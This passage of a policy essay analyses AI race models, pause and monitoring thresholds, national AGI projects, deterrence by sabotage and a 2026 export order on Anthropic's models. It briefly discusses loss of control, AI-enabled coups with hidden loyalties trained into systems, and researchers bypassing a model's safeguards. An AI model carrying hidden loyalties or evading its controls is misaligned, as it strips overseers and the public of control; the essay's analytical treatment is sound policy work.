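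The most hopeful result comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe, which lowers its chance of winning. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

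For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state is willing to pause if the other does. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. Between the two thresholds, a pause requires the states to trust each other. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses while the weaker state gambles on overtaking it.

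Armstrong and colleagues' model already covers a disaster worse than defeat, as low enmity, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from that model. The two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. The new results come from giving states only two options and letting luck affect who wins. In the older model, even the smallest edge decides the winner, so two equally capable teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions, however low their enmity. When luck matters, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing becomes reasonable.

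They also argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. That would make a moratorium more attractive if nothing else changed. But if officials also come to expect a fast takeoff, they may value winning more, which would raise the thresholds again.

### Are two rivals better than ten?

Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that more competitors generally make a race more dangerous. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each lab races harder when there are more labs. By contrast, in Polborn's 2025 model, one developer is safest, two are worst, and adding more beyond two reduces recklessness.

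This is partly because Polborn assumes a different source of danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas in Polborn's, every player deploys something and the least careful one determines the risk for all. When many players compete, dropping one more restriction improves a player's chance of winning only slightly but still endangers its survival. The result also requires a fairly small prize. According to Polborn's formula, a third rival reduces recklessness only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears a disaster. If that player values winning more, a third rival increases recklessness, as in the other models.

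A planner who wants to merge projects should therefore be careful about stopping at two. Going from five developers to two might reduce the danger if only the first AI matters, but could increase it if both remaining developers deploy their systems and small differences decide who dominates.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a disaster is total and hits everyone equally. Bova and colleagues note that this need not mean extinction, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would have the same effect on developers. Many accidents, though, would mainly hurt the company responsible, which gives it a private reason to be careful. Tan finds that penalizing the company that deploys an unsafe AI can remove the incentive to race recklessly, but in the two-player model the penalty has to be twice each player's loss from a disaster. No company could pay that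 for a global catastrophe, so penalties work better for smaller accidents.

Tan doubts that the warning from a smaller accident would slow the race, because a greater fear of disaster cancels out just as the original fear did. This conclusion depends on the assumption that holding back makes nobody safer. Tan accepts that a warning could work if it led governments to introduce penalties or make the winner share the prize.

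Another common objection is that safety work does not always slow a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that AI needs some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. For example, a company that wants customers to trust its software agents has to stop them from deleting customers' files. The objection is right about safety work that makes up for the time it takes, so the models exaggerate how much a race would reduce safety. It does not apply to precautions that only cause delay, such as months of extra testing for a rare but catastrophic fault.

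In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, after both of its leaders resigned. Tan cites the decision as evidence that companies trade safety for speed. The decision is weak evidence by itself, because a company can close one team and do similar work in others.

The most serious simplification is that each side usually chooses only once. Real developers watch each other's releases and can change course, and Roussel and colleagues list this first among their model's limitations. Allowing repeated choices does not necessarily make a race safer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on competition between the United States and China, found that the rivalry became more unstable when repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes were added. In simulations by Han and colleagues,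 teams that began safely and then copied their rival's last move did well in long races, but they could not stop unsafe teams from taking over in short races with a 60% risk of a setback.

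## What changes when rivals can watch and answer each other

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Both men made slowing down depend on what their rivals do, and a model in which everyone chooses only once cannot represent such conditions.

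### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing more slowly so that safety work keeps up. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Before a disaster, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

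Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that a firm's own racing raises its profits by 50% a year while its rival's racing lowers them by 40% a year. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace along the threshold, so pacing together costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth. Assume for simplicity that the danger is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Both firms are then better off pacing together if the danger is more than 5% a year.

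A firm loses much more by slowing down alone. If it is slightly ahead and drops to half speed while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 25 points of growth and the rival gives up none. That is worthwhile only if the danger is above 25% a year.

These two limits divide races into three kinds. Below 5%, only racing can last, because either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown. Between 5% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Above 25%, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

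In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but may still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. So the leader races, even though both firms would earn more if they paced together.

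Greater danger gives a firm more reason to hold back, because a disaster would ruin its rival too. The firm can therefore rely on the rival's interest in survival, even if it trusts the rival in nothing else. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster did not affect the choice because holding back made nobody safer, but here holding back removes the danger if the rival does the same.

Patience and faster safety work also favour pacing. If safety work advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example, the two limits would fall to 2.5% and 12.5%.

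A fast takeoff could have the opposite effect. Suppose AI doubled the firms' top speed but safety work continued at its old pace. By the same arithmetic, the limits would rise to 15% and 75%. Pacing was possible under the old limits at a danger of 10% a year, but now only racing would be. The limits would rise less if AI also sped up safety research. A fast takeoff would probably also be more dangerous, which would favour restraint.

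The outcome also depends on how far safety already lags behind the firms. If it lags too far, the leader in the model races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and the existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. Developers will therefore find it easier to agree on pacing early than after a long race.

I think the weakest assumption is that both firms know how large the danger is. In the example, a firm that puts the danger at 3% a year would rather race, even if its rival puts it at 10% and is willing to pace. Real developers disagree by much more than that. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to others.

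### How soon rivals can see

A firm can respond only to what it can see, and much of AI development is hidden. The capability gap is the difference between what a developer's internal systems can do and what the public knows they can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this gap as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, with the rival learning of the capability when it is deployed.

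If the lag is six months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but that only stops the lead from growing. A longer lag increases both the lead and the temptation to cheat. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the invented example, with firms that discount future profits at 25% a year.

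| Danger above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing cannot hold |
| 6% | 3 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 20% | 5.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

At 25%, the lag stops mattering because racing is so dangerous that a firm would not gain from it even if its rival never responded. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

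Most of these lags look generous, but they shrink as the race speeds up. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, every lag would be a tenth as long, and the three months would become nine days. A monitoring system quick enough for today's pace could therefore be far too slow during a takeoff.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic came close to this, but because of Anthropic's redactions, rivals learned less than the evaluators did. A developer can lengthen the lag while appearing cautious to the public if it stops releasing models but keeps developing them. Its rivals then lose their best evidence of how far it has got.

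### When each waits for the other to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop developing more capable systems but can never start again. The danger comes from that development, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

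If a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind while the firm keeps endangering both. When the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain. When the delay is short, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first. They may therefore go past the safe stopping point, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

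Faster news can do harm if the firms also suspect each other of being unwilling to stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh work through an extreme case in which continued development causes a disaster once a year on average, if we read their unit of time as a year. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, neither ever stops. Each would rather continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when news travels faster. If news takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

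These figures show that a moderately fast inspection system can be worse than a slow one, so planners cannot assume that every improvement in monitoring will help. The figures are not suitable for designing an inspection system.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe an exception to the rule that greater danger favours restraint. Danger encourages a firm to stop only if stopping makes it safer. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a higher level of lasting danger can prolong the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have little to lose by continuing.

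### Why the older model points the other way

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. This seems to contradict the case for visibility, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can never revise it. A leader that learns its rival is close behind can use this knowledge only to cut its precautions. It cannot offer to keep them for as long as its rival does the same, because neither side can see the other's choice and respond to it.

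The models differ most clearly when two competitors are exactly equal and know it. They take no precautions in the older model, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* they can hold back together forever if the danger is great enough, because each will notice if the other speeds up.

The two results also concern different information. A public benchmark might show that a rival is one month behind without showing how carefully it tests its models. The developer in the lead would then know that it has little time to spare, but would have no way to reward the rival's caution. An inspector's report that both developers have kept to an agreed pace would let each reward the other's caution, but would not show how close they are. A planner should therefore consider what kind of information a disclosure would reveal, as well as how much.

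Real races lie between the two models, and a fast takeoff would bring them closer to the older one. If the last stretch of development takes three weeks and rivals need a month to notice it, each developer in effect chooses once.

A visible promise can help even when rivals don't interact repeatedly. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a company can usually reverse a policy it adopted on its own.

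### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, and their main regressions cover 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran a company that raced against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

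A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all earnings from the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and they expected a person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both maximums. The researchers then added the 10% condition, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the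 other two conditions in direct comparisons but not in the regressions.

The large prize for a tiny lead probably mattered more than the maximum risk, which may be one reason the difference between 60% and 90% had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win, and it brings a setback risk of under 7% with the 60% maximum and 10% with the 90% maximum. The expected earnings are then about 103 and 99 units, respectively.

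The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That may be because some pairs played less safely than others throughout. When the researchers allowed each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

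The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result was significant only in the regression that also included first-round choices (p = 0.048), and the estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The researchers caution that none of these associations shows what caused a player's choice.

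The risk in this game was private, so a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a disaster ruins both firms. The experiment therefore cannot show whether shared danger makes people hold back, or whether falling behind would make them risk everyone's survival. It offers tentative evidence that people respond to a rival's behaviour in kind. Pacing depends on such responses, but they can also spread unsafe behaviour once one side starts it.

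### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. The rate of choosing Unsafe varied far more between models than people's average rate did between conditions. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

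Models with similar averages could still follow different rules. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each group's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always under the 10% maximum and almost never under the 90% one. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's move was mostly a sign of which condition they were in, which is why Opus 5 appears to respond strongly to it.

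A model may format its moves correctly without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked understanding in detail for only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Wording also strongly affected how models played. The researchers described the company's executive to them as more or less willing to take risks, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

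These results are weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if it helped run a real developer. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who rehearses a plan by having language models play the rivals, because the choice of model or a sentence in the prompt could determine whether a simulated rival shows restraint.

### What to ask of a plan

If a plan relies on rivals following a leading developer's six-month slowdown, its evaluators should ask what those rivals will be able to see. The developer can easily announce a slowdown without following through, and it can stop releasing models while continuing to build them. Rivals would need evidence about its unreleased models and how much computing power it uses to build new ones. According to an article in Lawfare, no lab has paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. The article cites Anthropic's own condition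 that each lab must be able to verify that the others have stopped, which would be technically difficult.

The judge should also compare how long the evidence would take to arrive with how long the plan expects the takeoff to last. A two-month wait would leave rivals one month to respond in a three-month takeoff, but would hardly matter in a ten-year one. A plan that assumes a fast takeoff therefore needs monitoring that is already working when the takeoff begins.

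Rivals might want to match the developer's slowdown but be legally unable to agree to it, since Lawfare warns that antitrust law might condemn a pause among competitors. They might threaten to resume racing if the developer cheats, but the threat deters cheating only if they still have the staff and computing power to catch up. If the plan openly aims at a decisive strategic advantage, rivals may see no point in matching a temporary slowdown. Whoever writes such a plan should then expect them to race, steal the developer's models or sabotage its data centres, and should include the harm from those responses when assessing the plan.

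## When the plan is a single national project

Merging a country's leading AI developers into one government-backed project would alarm the country's rivals. Supporters reply that such a project would be harder to steal from than any company, and that it could slow down when safety required it because it would have no competitors at home.

### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a single national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to compress about a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that a lead of a few months could then become military dominance. He did not think a start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese intelligence, or that a start-up's chief executive should command it. He predicted that the US government would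 take charge by 2027 or 2028.

His point about security is hard to answer, because AI companies' defences fall well short of what is needed to stop a determined state. A government can vet staff, run counter-intelligence and build isolated data centres, and it would have one organisation to protect instead of several.

A merger would also end the race among American developers. Under one set of assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is 45% with five teams and 23% with two. Four American developers and one Chinese developer would make five teams, and a merged American project facing China would make two. Pooling chips and researchers should also lengthen the American lead. A project eighteen months ahead could spend a year on safety tests and still finish first, which a company two months ahead of its nearest rival cannot do. Voters could also remove the president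 in charge of the project, whereas they have no say over who runs a company.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted its "Manhattan Project-like" programme to fund leading AI companies through multiyear contracts. This is well short of nationalisation. Others want the state to go further, for reasons that have little to do with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counters that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, always on the same grounds.

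### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence, but it accepts the main premises of those who want to race. These are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival.

The first premise already assumes a fast takeoff. If AI improved military power gradually, other states would keep up by building their own systems, or would see the threat coming and intervene early. The advantage is decisive only if the leap is very quick and the AI can also neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent.

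Katzke and Futerman conclude from these premises that a national project raises the risk of war. A rival that accepts the premises would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack on data centres to permanent subjection. They consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either. It might not discover the project, but this is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres and power supplies. Or it might expect to win, but then the race is close and neither side has a lead it can use to work on safety.

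Better security does not remove the problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by spying has more reason to attack. Security can also fail, as it did in the original Manhattan Project, which leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

If these premises hold, losing control of the AI is also worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it. A fast takeoff leaves little time to develop control methods, and a race draws money and people away from that work. Katzke and Futerman claim only that loss of control is more likely if the racers' premises hold, and they take no position on how likely it is in general.

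Finally, an AI that gave its controllers a decisive advantage over foreign armies would give them the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services could use it to carry out a coup, so democracy would depend on their goodwill. A state would benefit from the project only if it avoided war, loss of control of the AI and domestic tyranny.

The risk of war is the least certain of these. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack much more likely. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already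 end up fighting.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a lead would bring the benefits Aschenbrenner hoped for. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that Washington could use its strength to set up an international safety regime. For that to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, then give in to pressure or lose a war without unacceptable damage. The United States might also lose the race, and even if it won, its government would have to want the safety regime.

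The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to people who accept its premises. Someone who expects a ten-year takeoff might want a national project to keep model weights away from criminals and spies, not to dominate anyone. Such a project would alarm rivals less, but it would be harder to justify as an emergency measure.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still say that a country has no choice but to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view with the following payoffs, where the American payoff comes first in each cell.

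| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the countries choose only once, neither can trust the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own.

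Katzke and Futerman think the countries are instead in a trust dilemma, where each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table lists the two payoffs in the opposite order. Read in the usual order, it would describe a game in which holding back is always best.)

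Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, and even mediocre inspections might give a government that much confidence. But this threshold depends on the invented payoff of 10, and if mutual restraint were worth 3, p would have to be above 50%.

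Being left behind is the worst outcome in both tables, but they differ on whether winning alone is better than nobody building superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the first table to weaken the case for racing. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of winning alone from 4 to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if China races, so a government with any doubt that China will hold back would still race. Holding back can be the better choice only if winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

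Katzke and Futerman give an example of how close the choice can be. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it would build, because that carries the lower risk.

This calculation leaves out the other two dangers. If the project also has a 5% chance of provoking a ruinous war and a 10% chance of its controllers overthrowing the government, the chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%. Building now then carries a 23% risk, and holding back is slightly safer. If an inspection agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer even without counting those two dangers.

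However, a president who expects to control the project may not count the 10% risk of tyranny as a drawback. Without it, the risk from building is 14.5%, and racing looks better again. The trust dilemma therefore describes a country's interests better than those of whoever would run its project.

If the situation is a trust dilemma, much depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic, because satellites can see large data centres and a superintelligence project should look different from civilian AI. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Anthropic is more pessimistic and judges training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Civilian and military AI have also become harder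 to tell apart. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, one for the general public and one for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

### Is China racing?

In either table, a government that is sure its rival is racing should race too, so the evidence about China matters. Rendall and colleagues do not think it shows a race to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears falling behind.

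American behaviour has been inconsistent too. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would rule the world would probably not let its rival buy the equipment to build one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and that many developers let anyone download their leading models.

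This is fairly good evidence that China had no open crash programme, but weaker evidence that it had no secret one, since a government that feared a pre-emptive attack would hide its efforts. It is also of little use for predicting what China will do. China is certainly competing in AI, and Goldstein describes it as determined to erase the American lead in computing power. An announced American project could turn that competition into the race the project's planners feared.

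### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose an alternative to racing that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state lets its rivals know that it will disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by physical attack. If every state expects this, none has a reason to try to build superintelligence. The proposal uses the danger of attack, which Katzke and Futerman cite as a reason not to race, to deter every state.

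Threatening to attack a rival's data centres does not require trust, and it could buy time for safety research if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seemed imminent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the approach deserves further study for this reason, but they doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. The threat also works only if all the important governments already believe that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not expect an attack, so the threat will not deter it.

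Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in a 2025 essay that *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One difficulty is that a state might attack a data centre because it wrongly believes a superintelligence is being trained there. A fast takeoff makes this mistake more likely, because a government with only three weeks to act would have little time to check.

Deterrence also fits badly with a single national project. The better a project protects itself against spies and hackers, the fewer quiet ways a rival has to stop it. If a project reached the highest level of security, missiles might be the only way left to stop it. Putting the whole project in one place would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

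### Who would hold the power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effects on racing and security unclear. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but government involvement could intensify the one with China. A single project would get more help with security, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought tentatively opposed merging because it would concentrate power. When several developers compete, each has a reason to sell its best systems widely, and none has the strongest AI to itself. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the officials who oversee it.

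*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describes how a small group might use such a position. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever heads the organisation. Someone with access to the training process could also give the systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to any later generations they helped to build. A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop the coup.

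A single project would make exclusive access almost automatic. The other two dangers also exist with several developers, but rival companies could inspect one another's systems, and an army that bought AI from three suppliers would be harder to capture than an army with only one. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of access to powerful capabilities.

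Supporters of a merger can reply that private companies are dangerous too, since a chief executive could also attempt a coup, and that a government project could answer to a board from several parties, independent inspectors and the courts. This is a fair reply if those checks are in place before the project begins. But planners who expect a takeoff within months are likely to postpone them, and the project's leaders may later be strong enough to refuse them.

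### The June 2026 access order

A government can control an AI developer without owning it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

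Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

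The order came eight days after Anthropic publicly warned about recursive self-improvement, but only the timing connects the two. Officials justified the order by citing concerns about misuse of the models. Goldstein mentions both events as signs of Anthropic's growing importance to national security and does not claim that one caused the other. The case shows how a government can take control of a frontier model at a time of alarm, but it is not evidence that takeoff warnings lead governments to do so.

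The department acted quickly and with few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risks. The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that sending a question to a model and getting an answer counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on this ground.

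The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It had also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on rules for future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

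This gives defenders of state control some encouragement. The government stopped a model within hours, obtained stronger safeguards and gave the model back less than three weeks later, much faster than any legislature could have acted. The order may even have slowed AI-assisted research for a while. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* says the order cut Anthropic off from a model that had meaningfully sped up the company's own work. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) objects that the real problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, which no order against one model can stop.

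Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress needs to set standards and a procedure for such decisions. This arrangement would let the state stop dangerous models without making it their only developer. It would also keep available the kind of evidence that mattered most in June, when Anthropic could dispute the government's case by running the same test on other companies' models. Under a single national project, there might be no comparable models to test and no company free to publish the result.

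## What to keep secret and what to disclose

When US officials called Fable 5 dangerous in June, Anthropic answered with test results and didn't have to publish the model or explain how it was built. Plans that call for secrecy often treat test results, the model and the methods used to build it as a single secret, although disclosing test results carries very different risks from disclosing a model.

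### Four kinds of secret

| What a developer could disclose | Who gains | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Outside researchers, and firms and countries that cannot train their own models | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Research methods | Academics and other developers | Rivals with enough chips to use them |
| Capability levels | Legislators, the public, and anyone who has to prepare defences | Rivals, who may race harder |
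| Safety evidence and decisions | Other developers' safety staff, outside scientists, voters | Attackers looking for weak safeguards |

Model weights are the riskiest thing to release because nobody can take them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and train away its refusals.

A terrorist group gains little from a better way to train a model on 100,000 chips, but a rival company might save months. Training methods are also hard to protect, since an employee can use them at a new job without copying any files.

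A developer can disclose a system's capability levels without revealing how to build it. This still helps rivals, because they will pursue an ability with more confidence once they know it is possible.

Safety evidence includes test results, incident reports and the reasons for continuing or stopping a project. Much of it is harmless to publish, but a precise account of how to fool a monitoring system could help someone do it again. Most current disputes about disclosure concern safety evidence that also reveals research methods.

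### The case for secrecy

One of the earliest arguments for secrecy at a major developer assumed a fast takeoff. Shortly after OpenAI launched in December 2015, someone sent Elon Musk, one of its founders, a Scott Alexander blog essay questioning the organisation's promise of openness. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, responded on January 2, 2016, in an email that Internal Tech Emails reproduces from the court case between Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

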